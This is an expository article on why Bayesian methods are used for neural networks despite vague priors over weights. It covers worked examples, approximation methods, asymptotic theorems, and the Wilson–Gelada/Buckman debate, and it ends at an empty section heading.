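# Why Bayesian methods are used for deep learning when priors over network weights are hard to specify

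## Neural networks as conditional probabilities

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, whereas ordinary training searches for a single good setting of them. Bayesian training starts with a distribution over settings, called the prior, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data, which gives the posterior. Predictions are then averaged over many plausible networks. The main attraction is a better account of uncertainty. For example, a network that classifies medical scans should assign low confidence to its prediction for a scan unlike anything in its training set, but ordinary networks often assign high confidence.

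The idea dates from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Radford Neal described Bayesian training by random simulation in a technical report the same year. His 1994 doctoral thesis became the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), in which he argued that Bayesian methods let people use complex networks on limited data without fear of overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training data that will not recur.

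Critics of Bayesian deep learning have long objected that Bayes' rule needs a prior, and hardly anyone can say before training what a network's weights should be. Defenders usually start by observing that a network is already a conditional probability, so Bayes' rule applies to it.

### What a network computes

A network takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image written out as a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function s to the result. With l₀ = x, layer i computes

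lᵢ = sᵢ(Wᵢ lᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

and the last layer gives the output, f(x,θ). A common choice for s is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol θ stands for all the matrices and biases together, and "weights" here covers both. There are a lot of them even in a small network: one with 784 input pixels, a single hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs has 79,510.

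Probability comes in with the reading of the outputs. A classifier has one output per class, and these raw scores can be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(y = k | x, θ) = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j).

If the scores for cat, dog and rabbit are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model does the same over its vocabulary, with the preceding text as x and the next word as y. Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that a given context has no unique next word, so a distribution is the natural output.

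When y is a quantity such as a temperature, the standard approach is to treat the network's output as a mean and add normally distributed noise, so that y = f(x,θ) + ε with ε ~ N(0, σ²). Then p(y|x,θ) is the normal density N(f(x,θ), σ²). In the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) call the normal distribution an arbitrary choice, though a common one because it is mathematically convenient.

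A network with weights θ assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every possible output for a given input. With the data held fixed, this is a function of θ called the likelihood. If the outputs in a dataset D of n input-output pairs are independent given the inputs and θ, the likelihood for D is the product of the n individual probabilities or densities.

Training a network with cross-entropy or squared-error loss already maximises a likelihood. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign, which turns maximising into minimising. For a classifier, the result is the sum of −log p(correct class | x, θ), known as the cross-entropy loss. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a rabbit. For a normal likelihood, each term is the scaled squared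 error (y − f(x,θ))²/2σ² plus a constant.

Softmax outputs are nonnegative and sum to 1 by construction, but that alone does not make them match how often outcomes occur. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. On a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 50 percent for every picture is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

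### Bayes' rule for weights

The likelihood runs from weights to data: given θ, how probable are these outputs? After training one would like to go the other way and ask which weights are probable, given the data. Bayes' rule does the inversion:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D).

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(θ|D) the posterior. The notation p(D|θ) is shorthand for the probability of the training outputs given the training inputs and θ, since the network is a model of outputs only. The formula also assumes, as Miani notes, that the weights are independent of the inputs, so that seeing unlabelled inputs alone would not change anyone's distribution over θ. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence,

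p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ,

the probability of the training outputs averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and serves to make the posterior integrate to one.

To predict the output y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y*|x*,D) = ∫ p(y*|x*,θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution, which most users want because they care about predictions rather than the weights themselves. It is about as sharp as each plausible network's prediction when the networks agree about x*, and more spread out when they disagree.

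A much cheaper option is to keep only the single setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

θ_MAP = arg max [log p(D|θ) + log p(θ)].

The negative log posterior is, up to a constant, the usual loss plus a penalty that comes from the prior. With a normal prior centred on zero, the penalty is weight decay, which is standard in network training. Much everyday deep learning therefore amounts to maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) do not count MAP estimation as properly Bayesian, because it does not average over the posterior.

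### An example with one weight

Take the smallest possible "network", with a single weight and no nonlinearity: y = θx + ε, where the noise ε is normal with variance 1. There is one observation, x = 1 and y = 2. Suppose the prior on θ is N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Up to constants, the log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior,

−½(2 − θ)² − ½θ² = −(θ − 1)² + constant,

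and this is the logarithm of a normal density with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The data alone point to a slope of 2 and the prior to a slope of 0. The two are equally precise, so the posterior mean falls halfway.

For a new input x, the predictive distribution is also normal. Its mean is x times the posterior mean, and its variance is x² times the posterior variance, plus the noise variance of 1. At x = 3, the mean is 3 and the variance is 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. The table compares these results with those from a much wider prior, N(0,100). Its last column gives the posterior mean after 100 observations, all at x = 1, with an average y of 2.

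| Prior on θ | Posterior after one observation | Predictive variance at x = 3 | Posterior mean after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(1, 0.5) | 5.5 | 1.98 |
| N(0, 100) | N(1.98, 0.99) | 9.9 | 2.00 |

With one observation, switching from one prior to the other moves the estimated slope from 1 to almost 2 and nearly doubles the predictive variance. With a hundred observations, the two priors give nearly the same answer, and the predictive variance at x = 3 is about 1.09 under both.

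In this example, a point estimate also leaves out the uncertainty about θ. The MAP estimate under the narrow prior is θ = 1, and a prediction at x = 3 from that value alone has mean 3 and variance 1, where the variance comes only from the noise. Under this prediction, the probability of an output of 6 or more is about 1 in 740, compared with about 1 in 10 under the full posterior predictive. If the true slope is 2, the actual probability is 1 in 2.

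The predictive variance of 5.5 has two parts. The 1 is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outputs and remains however much data one collects. The 4.5 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. It falls to 0.09 after the hundred observations, and it grows with the square of x, so it is largest far from the data. A single trained network does not account for epistemic uncertainty. Miani gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which will still return an answer for a picture of a pizza.

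Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either one depending on the choice of model and input features. Suppose the "noise" in y were really the effect of a second quantity that nobody had recorded. Once someone measures that quantity and adds it as an input, part of the variance that was treated as irreducible can be explained by a weight the model has to learn.

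### Why real networks need approximations

The one-weight posterior took a line of algebra, but nobody can compute the posterior for a real network exactly. The numerator, p(D|θ)p(θ), is easy to compute for any particular θ by running the network on the data, multiplying the probabilities, and multiplying by the prior. The denominator is hard because it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. With one weight, a hundred evenly spaced trial values would give a good approximation. A grid that fine for ten weights has 10²⁰ points, and the small image classifier described earlier has 79,510 weights. The one-weight example didn't need a grid because the output was linear in θ and a normal prior combined with a normal likelihood gives a normal posterior. That algebra no longer works when the network has nonlinear layers.

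Jospin and colleagues note that even if the denominator were known, sampling directly from a distribution with so many dimensions would still be prohibitively difficult. The posterior also tends to have many separate peaks, partly because many weight settings compute the same function. Practical work therefore relies on approximations, four of which recur throughout the literature.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates a long sequence of weight settings, each a random modification of the one before. In the basic version, a rule accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of two posterior densities, from which the unknown p(D) cancels. In the long run, the sequence visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The final prediction is the average of the sampled networks' predictions. Neal's early work used a variant now called Hamiltonian Monte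 Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to make long moves that are still accepted. Given enough time, MCMC represents the posterior most faithfully of the four methods, but it can take very long, and every stored sample is a complete network. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling is ready for much wider use, but puts its typical applications today at millions of weights, far below the size of large language models.

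Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution q that gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Gradient descent adjusts the means and variances to bring q as close as possible to the real posterior. In practice, this means maximising the average of log p(D|θ) under q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Neither term involves p(D). The method doubles the number of quantities to learn and cannot represent correlations between weights. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) lists the second limitation among the drawbacks that come with the method's convenience.

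The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and centres a normal distribution on the MAP estimate. It sets the spread from the curvature of the loss at that point, with smaller variance in directions where the loss curves more sharply. This is exact for the one-weight example because the log posterior is a parabola. MacKay used the method in 1992 and, according to Arbel and colleagues, found high predictive uncertainty away from the training data. However, the approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, and Hauberg says bluntly in the lecture *Bayesian deep learning* (2026) that the plain version performs badly on anything but tiny networks.

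A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. It averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, and researchers disagree about whether the result approximates a posterior at all. But ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates, and most new methods are compared against them.

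### From one weight to millions

All four methods address a computational problem, which better algorithms and more hardware ease. Choosing p(θ) is a separate problem. In the worked example, θ is a slope, which people can have views about. If x is a dose of fertiliser in grams and y is a plant's extra growth in centimetres, a gardener may well know that a slope of ten centimetres per gram is impossible. Under the prior N(0,100), that value is quite plausible, so the gardener has a reason to prefer a narrower prior.

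The weight that connects the 41st unit of one hidden layer to the 7th unit of the next has no unit of measurement and no meaning outside the network. Its effect on the output depends on the values of all the other weights, so we cannot use facts about plants, images or sentences to judge whether 0.3 is a more plausible value than −2. Arbel and colleagues attribute the difficulty of choosing a prior to the large number of weights and the obscure relation between the weights and the function that the network computes.

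The choice of prior can still matter with a large dataset, even though a hundred observations made it harmless for the slope. Suppose the example had a second input, with its own weight and an independent prior, and this input was zero in every observation. The posterior for the new weight would be exactly its prior, however many observations there were, and any prediction for a case where the input is not zero would depend on that prior. Large networks are often overparametrised, with more weights than they need to fit their training data, so the data provide almost no information about many combinations of weights. For those combinations, the posterior is mostly the prior, which someone had to choose without a view about what it should be.

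## The argument for Bayes' rule without strong priors

Jospin and colleagues concede the critics' point about priors but still defend using Bayesian methods for deep learning. They argue that a network already represents p(y|x,θ), and that Bayes' formula is "an appropriate tool to invert conditional probabilities", even for someone with little insight into p(θ). They mention that strong theoretical principles support the formula, but focus on practical benefits instead.

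Written out in full, the argument is:

- A network with weights θ gives a probability p(y|x,θ) for each output.
- After training, we want to know which weights are probable given the data, which is p(θ|D).
- Bayes' rule is the correct way to get from p(D|θ) to p(θ|D).
- It is still the right rule to use when we know little about p(θ).

Most of the argument for Bayes' rule is uncontroversial, because the rule follows from writing the joint probability of θ and D in two ways, as p(D|θ)p(θ) and p(θ|D)p(D). People disagree about whether the rule is still worth using when p(θ) is close to a guess.

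The word "invert" is a little misleading, because a likelihood has no inverse without a prior. Almost any distribution q(θ) can be the posterior, since a prior proportional to q(θ)/p(D|θ) will produce it if that expression can be normalised. The likelihood alone therefore rules out very few posteriors, and how much the prior matters depends on how strongly the data favour some weights over others.

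Two candidate networks, A and B, are enough to show this. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B removes p(D) and leaves

p(A|D)/p(B|D) = [p(D|A)/p(D|B)] × [p(A)/p(B)].

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If A has a prior probability of 0.01, its prior odds are 1 to 99. Data that are 1000 times more probable under A raise the odds to 1000 to 99, which is a probability of 0.91.

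| Prior probability of A | Posterior, likelihood ratio 1000 to 1 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

If the likelihood ratio is 1000 to 1 in favor of A, people who started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 for A both end up favoring A. A second, independent dataset of the same strength would raise even a starting probability of 0.0001 to 0.99. If the ratio is 1 to 1, the posterior equals the prior, however much such data arrive.

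A trained network fits its training data so much better than a network with random weights that no reasonable prior could reverse the comparison. But a large network can fit the same data with many different weight settings, and the likelihood ratio between those is close to one, so the prior largely determines which is more probable. Defenders of Bayesian deep learning have given several reasons why weak knowledge of p(θ) is tolerable, and each is hardest to defend in this second case.

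### Coherence

Most theoretical arguments for Bayes' rule are based on consistency. The physicist Richard Cox published one in 1946. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers, that the belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and that the belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A. He also required that different ways of calculating the same belief agree. Under some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that degrees of belief must obey the sum and product rules of probability, up to a change of scale. Bayes' rule follows directly from the product rule.

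In Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book argument of 1931, a probability is the price someone will pay for a bet. Someone whose probability for rain is 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains. If they also give a probability of 0.6 to no rain, they will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets certain to be worth a dollar. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one.

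Later philosophers extended the argument to changes of belief over time. Suppose A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and some data D have a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.8 if D occurs, but a forecaster plans to move only to 0.6. Before the data arrive, a bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if A is right, and agrees to refund the price if D does not occur. This is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. If D occurs, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the forecaster's new price of 60 cents, for a profit of 20 cents. The bookmaker also offers the forecaster an even bet of 10 cents on D, which the forecaster considers fair because D has a probability of 0.5. The forecaster wins this bet only if D occurs, and so loses 10 cents overall whether or not it does.

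In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from preferences between actions. One of his axioms is that if you prefer one action to another when an event occurs, and also when it does not, you should prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. He proved that people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

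These arguments support updating by Bayes' rule, but they don't determine which prior to start from. A forecaster who begins at 0.01 for A and moves to 0.04 after seeing D is just as safe from the bookmaker as one who moves from 0.5 to 0.8. In Savage's theorem, the prior is whatever distribution a person's preferences reveal. Someone who uses a standard normal prior because the software suggests it has revealed no preferences about weights, and might well refuse to bet at the odds the prior implies. For such a person, the theorems show only that the calculation is consistent with its inputs.

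A bad prior can also undermine these guarantees. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) collects several such results. Eaton and Freedman (2004) extended the Dutch book argument to show that users of bad priors can be led into bets that lose money on average. This holds even for some Jeffreys priors, which were designed for cases where little is known. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Savage's guarantee of optimal decisions fails when the prior is misspecified. With a bad prior, comparing models by their marginal likelihood can become meaningless and lead people to choose a worse one. PAC-Bayesian methods, which choose a distribution over weights by bounding its error on new data, can then generalise better than the Bayesian posterior.

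None of this contradicts Cox, de Finetti or Savage. Coherence requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, whereas Fortuin is concerned with how decisions turn out when those beliefs may be wrong. A prior that integrates to one protects against bets that are certain to lose, but not against bets that usually lose. Engineers who want a medical classifier to be uncertain about the right scans need the second kind of protection, and for that the quality of the prior matters.

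### When the data outweigh the prior

A more practical defence is that enough data will correct a poor prior. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise. Suppose n independent observations come from a model with true parameters θ₀, and write θ̂ for the parameters that maximise the likelihood. Under conditions discussed below, as n grows the posterior approaches a normal distribution,

p(θ|D) ≈ N(θ̂, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n).

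Here I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, the average of ∇log p(y|x,θ) times its own transpose, evaluated at θ₀. It measures how strongly small changes in each parameter affect the model's predictions. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) defines "approaches" as convergence in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set shrinks to zero. The prior does not appear in the limit.

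*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates Bayes' rule by estimating the frequency of a yes-or-no outcome. The prior is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which acts like having already seen two of each outcome. After k positive results in N trials, the posterior mean is (k + 2)/(N + 4). With 7 positives in 10 trials, the posterior mean is 0.64, compared with a raw frequency of 0.70. With 700 in 1,000, it is 0.699, so the prior no longer matters for most purposes.

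The theorem requires the prior to have positive density around θ₀, because data cannot raise a density that starts at zero. The posterior must also concentrate around θ₀, which requires the data to distinguish θ₀ from every other parameter setting as n grows. The Fisher information must be invertible, so that the data are informative about every direction in parameter space. The standard version keeps the number of parameters fixed as n grows, although engineers often build larger networks when they have more data.

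*A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) points out that the model does not have to be correct. If the model is wrong, the posterior still concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But its spread is then generally wrong, which is a serious limitation for people who adopted the method to get reliable uncertainty estimates. According to *Variational bagging* (2025), a region with 95 percent posterior probability need not contain the best parameters in 95 percent of repeated experiments, even in the limit of infinite data.

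Neural networks break the conditions about distinguishing parameters. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, demonstrate this with a network of four weights,

f(x) = γ + δ s(α + βx),

where s is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose the true relationship is constant at ½. Setting γ = ½ and δ = 0 fits it perfectly. With δ at zero, the hidden unit is disconnected from the output, so α and β can take any values. The weights α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1 also fit perfectly. The data can never single out one true setting, because there isn't one.

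The Fisher information fails as well. With normal noise of variance one, it is the average of the gradient of f times its own transpose, and that gradient is

(δs′, δxs′, 1, s),

where s′ is the slope of the logistic function at α + βx. At δ = 0, the first two entries vanish for every x, so the matrix has two rows of zeros and no inverse. Plain logistic regression, f(x) = s(α + βx), has the gradient (s′, xs′), and its matrix is invertible as long as x varies. Adding just two weights to a textbook model is enough to lose the theorem.

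Larger networks have the same problem whenever they contain more hidden units than the true function needs. Statisticians call such models singular, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the term to networks of virtually any architecture. Even when the matrix is invertible, that may not help much. Chatterjee and Sudijono describe a long-standing conjecture, with much empirical support, that most of its eigenvalues are close to zero while a few are extremely large. If the eigenvalue in some direction is one in a million and the prior variance there is 1, it takes a million training examples for the data to carry as much weight in that direction as the prior.

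In some other fields, a change of parameters solves the problem. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) studies linear models of systems that change over time. In their standard form, these models cannot satisfy the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because many parameter settings describe the same system. They do satisfy it in a canonical form that removes this redundancy. Jospin and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to completely remove even one common source of redundancy from neural networks. Removing it might also be undesirable, because the redundancy may be part of what makes networks so flexible. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, if an input has any predictive relationship with the output, the best-fitting network always captures some of it. They also prove that, for typical smooth models that satisfy the identifiability conditions, there is always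 some relationship that the best fit misses entirely.

A different theorem covers the singular case. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises, gives the marginal likelihood for large n as

−log p(D) = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Sₙ is the average loss under the true distribution, while λ and m describe the geometry of the set of best-fitting weights. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. The theorem assumes a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, and replacing one such prior with another changes only the bounded term. So with a lot of data, even a singular model's overall score hardly depends on the prior.

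The argument that data can make up for a vague prior partly holds for predictions. The best-fitting weights all give the same predictions for inputs like those in the training set, so predictions there can converge even though the weights never do. But the same weights can disagree about unfamiliar inputs, where the data do not settle which predictions are right and the prior still matters. Those inputs are the main reason for wanting to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Fortuin objects to the common use of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to support vague priors, because its conditions often fail and because the prior can strongly influence the posterior when there are many parameters and limited data.

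### No free lunch

Jospin and colleagues also point out, citing David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, that critics who avoid Bayes' rule still make assumptions. Suppose each input has two yes-or-no features and a label of 0 or 1. There are then four possible inputs and 16 possible labelling functions. After a learner has seen the labels of three inputs, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the fourth input, so any prediction will be right for one function and wrong for the other. Averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does only as well as guessing on inputs it has not seen.

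To do better than guessing in practice, a method must therefore favour the functions that tend to occur. Jospin and colleagues take this to show that every supervised learning algorithm contains an implicit prior, which Bayesian methods at least make explicit. Weight decay, for example, corresponds to a normal prior over the weights.

The argument works well as a reply to critics who think ordinary training is free of assumptions, but it is weaker as a reason to prefer Bayesian methods. "Implicit prior" here means a tendency to choose some functions over others, and a learner can have that tendency without behaving as if it had updated a probability distribution. Writing down a prior also makes the preference among functions only partly explicit, because anyone can inspect the formula for p(θ), but the preference depends on the architecture too.

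The theorem also shows that a prior expressing complete ignorance about the function prevents learning about unseen inputs. A Bayesian who gives equal probability to all 16 functions in the example still gives the fourth label a probability of one half after seeing the other three. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and after seeing the labels of a million of them, the same Bayesian would still give a probability of one half for each of the remaining 48,576. All the functions that fit the data have the same likelihood, so they remain equally probable. A prior over weights chosen with little insight can therefore work only if the resulting distribution over functions is far from uniform. Fortuin takes the theorem as a reason to look for better priors, because no single prior suits every task but each task may have one that suits it well.

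### Admissibility

Statistical decision theory offers an argument that doesn't depend on beliefs at all. Choose a loss function, and define the risk of an estimation rule δ as its average loss over repeated data, for a given true θ:

R(θ,δ) = E[L(θ, δ(Y))].

A rule is inadmissible if another rule's risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved in his complete class theorems that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is either the Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. Under those conditions, people who refuse to choose a prior are either acting as if they had one or a sequence of them, or using a rule that they could improve on for some θ without doing worse for any other.

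Admissibility is a weak requirement, however. The rule "always estimate 3" ignores the data, but it is admissible because no other rule does as well when the truth is exactly 3. It is also a Bayes rule, for the prior that puts all its probability on 3. Wald's result is a reason to use some prior, but it doesn't rule out this one.

Minimaxity is a more demanding criterion. A rule is minimax if no other rule has a lower worst-case risk over all possible θ. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) applies both criteria to networks in a simple setting. The data are a single vector Y of p numbers, each equal to an unknown mean plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The task is to estimate the vector of means under squared-distance loss. The network only supplies the prior for these means. Its input is fixed, its weights have independent normal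 priors, and its p outputs are the means to be estimated. It is not trained on input-output pairs.

Estimating θ by Y has a risk of p for every θ, which is the minimax value. A Bayes rule pulls Y towards zero. In the simplest case, a single layer whose outputs have a prior variance of 1, the rule is Y/2 and its risk is p/4 + ‖θ‖²/4. With five means, this risk is 1.25 when they are all zero, exceeds the minimax value of 5 once ‖θ‖² is above 15, and is 26.25 when ‖θ‖ is 10.

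Coulson and Wells prove that ReLU networks of any fixed depth and width share this defect when p is at least 3 and the prior variances of the weights are fixed. The prior gives large outputs so little probability that the rule keeps shrinking large observations too much. Adding layers makes large outputs more probable, but this only moves the problem to larger values of θ. Increasing the width changes only the constants in the bounds. The rule is still admissible, as Bayes rules for ordinary priors like this one generally are, so admissibility does not rule out this defect.

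Coulson and Wells remedy this by putting a prior on the scale. They give the network's effective output variance a heavy-tailed distribution, BetaPrime(1, p/2 − 2), so a large observation counts as evidence that the variance is large. For p of at least 5, the resulting rule is minimax and admissible. They extend the result to predicting a whole distribution rather than a point, with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

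This result is useful to someone who knows little about p(θ), because it justifies a prior by its guaranteed performance, without requiring beliefs about the weights. It also shows that leaving the scale of the prior at a default value can hurt performance. It is unclear how far the result applies to networks trained on data, because the proofs concern one fixed input and address the size of the outputs, not how a network generalises from one input to another.

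### Averaging over weights

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, thinks the debate gives the prior too much attention. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), he argues that marginalisation, which means averaging over settings of the weights instead of choosing one, distinguishes the Bayesian approach. Like Arbel and colleagues, he therefore does not count MAP estimation as Bayesian.

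Wilson treats ordinary training as an extreme approximation to the posterior, with all the probability on a single setting of the weights. The approximation does little harm when the real posterior has one sharp peak. It can do a lot of harm with a large network, because many settings fit the data about equally well but make different predictions for new inputs. Averaging therefore matters most when the likelihood ratio between settings is close to 1, which is also when the prior matters most.

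An example shows why an imperfect prior may still be better than a point estimate. Suppose networks A and B fit the training data equally well, but for a new picture, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.01. The table shows the loss, −log p(correct class), for someone who keeps only A and for two people who average both networks' predictions using different priors.

| Method | Probability of "cat" | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is a dog | Average of the two |
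|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| Average, prior 0.9 on A | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2.23 | 1.17 |
| Average, prior 0.5 on A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the picture is equally likely to show a dog or a cat, the prior of 0.9 is poor, but it still halves the expected loss compared with keeping only A. This is the point of Wilson's question to critics, "what is the alternative?" Standard training also has to choose between A and B, and it then ignores the possibility that it chose wrongly.

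Wilson answers worries about vague priors by arguing that the prior over functions is the one that matters. A vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous because it would amount to white noise, with no connection between the outputs for similar inputs. But with a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, the architecture still gives the functions structure. On this view, someone with little insight into p(θ) can still build a good deal of knowledge into the model by choosing the architecture.

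This seems partly right, but averaging depends on the prior more than Wilson suggests. He argues that under a truly vague prior, each setting of the weights counts according to how well its function fits the data, so the average does not depend on how the weights are parametrised. But whether a prior is vague depends on the parametrisation. Suppose a line through the origin has a slope between 0 and 1, and there are no data. A flat prior on the slope gives it a mean of 0.5. A flat prior on the square of the slope is just as vague about the square, but gives the slope a mean of 0.67. At x = 3, the mean predictions are 1.5 and 2. When the likelihood does not determine how much each setting counts in the average, the prior does.

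The cat and dog example was also favourable because one of only two candidates was right. If a thousand networks fit the data and only one generalised well, equal priors would give that network a weight of one in a thousand in the average, and the other 999 would outweigh it. If ordinary training reliably found the good network, a point estimate would be much better than the average.

### Priors that favour the wrong networks

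In a blog post, the researchers Gelada and Buckman developed this worry into a general objection to Bayesian neural networks. The post followed an argument on Twitter in which Wilson had defended the method. They argue that Bayesian reasoning, which they accept in general, needs a highly informative prior to produce useful uncertainty estimates, and that nobody has shown that the usual priors are informative in the right way.

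The argument starts from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who found that networks can fit training images perfectly even when the labels are random. Let f* be the true function, and let D be a set of correctly labelled examples. Now add some wrongly labelled examples to D and train a network on the enlarged set until it fits everything. The resulting function, g, is correct on all of D and wrong on the added examples. If the labels contain no noise, D has a probability of 1 under both functions, so

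p(f*|D) = p(f*)/p(D) and p(g|D) = p(g)/p(D).

The ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. Gelada and Buckman call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if it gives similar probability to functions like f* and functions like g. They argue that with such a prior, no amount of data reduces the uncertainty about inputs outside the training set. More data can rule out a particular g by including inputs it gets wrong, but one can then construct another g that is wrong somewhere else.

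Gelada and Buckman suspect that normal priors on weights assign similar density to good and bad networks, for two reasons. Such priors assign similar density to nearby weights, and training usually moves the weights only a small distance from their random starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. They describe this part of their argument as speculation, and they acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks do generalise in practice. They suggest that this may be because the approximations do not get close to the true posterior. They think the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims good uncertainty estimates, since that amounts to claiming a good prior.

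Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, dispute the claim that a network's ability to fit random labels is evidence against vague priors. They distinguish a model's support, which is the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, from its inductive biases, which are the relative probabilities within that range. The ability to fit random labels shows only that the support is large. They consider large support desirable because data are sometimes mostly noise, and a model that excludes the truth from the start can never learn it. Generalisation depends on whether the model gives structured datasets much higher probability than noisy ones.

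Wilson and Izmailov also distinguish probability density from probability mass. Two weight settings can have the same posterior density while one sits in a broad region of similarly good settings and the other in a narrow one. Each region's contribution to the average depends on its mass, which is density times volume, and in high dimensions a small difference in width makes a large difference in volume. In 100 dimensions, a region that is 10 percent wider in every direction has almost 14,000 times the volume. Wilson and Izmailov argue that networks which generalise well tend to occupy the broad regions and so dominate the average. If so, regions with the similar prior densities that Gelada and Buckman point to can still have very different posterior probabilities.

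Wilson and Izmailov tested Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions and, with the kernel they used, favour smooth ones. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With random labels, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 10.4 percent on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same model reached 54.3 percent on the test images. A model can thus fit pure noise and still have a prior that helps it generalise. They also found that the marginal likelihood fell steadily as they corrupted a larger share of the labels, both for a Gaussian process on two of the classes and for a Bayesian neural network.

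By the product rule, the posterior odds between two ways of labelling some new images equal the ratio of the marginal likelihoods of the two complete datasets, each containing the old and new images. If a prior gives the correctly labelled dataset a higher marginal likelihood than the partly corrupted one, it will therefore favour the correct labels for the new images. Such a prior is not generalisation-agnostic in Gelada and Buckman's sense.

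The experiment is not decisive. For the neural network, Wilson and Izmailov estimated the marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior. They also compared correct labels with random ones. A network's likely mistakes, such as confusing huskies with wolves in snowy pictures, usually have some structure, and a prior that disfavours noise may not disfavour them. The argument about volume also depends on an assumption that good solutions occupy the larger regions, which needs checking for each architecture and type of data.

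Wilson and Izmailov accept that Bayesian neural networks are misspecified, and say that the prior probably gives far too much probability to solutions unlike the datasets people work with. They keep averaging and adjust the posterior for the mismatch, whereas Gelada and Buckman want evidence for the prior before they trust the average. Both sides accept that a useful prior must favour functions that generalise. Although Bayes' rule is valid, whether a particular network's prior favours such functions strongly enough is an empirical question.

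## Why weights are hard to hold beliefs about

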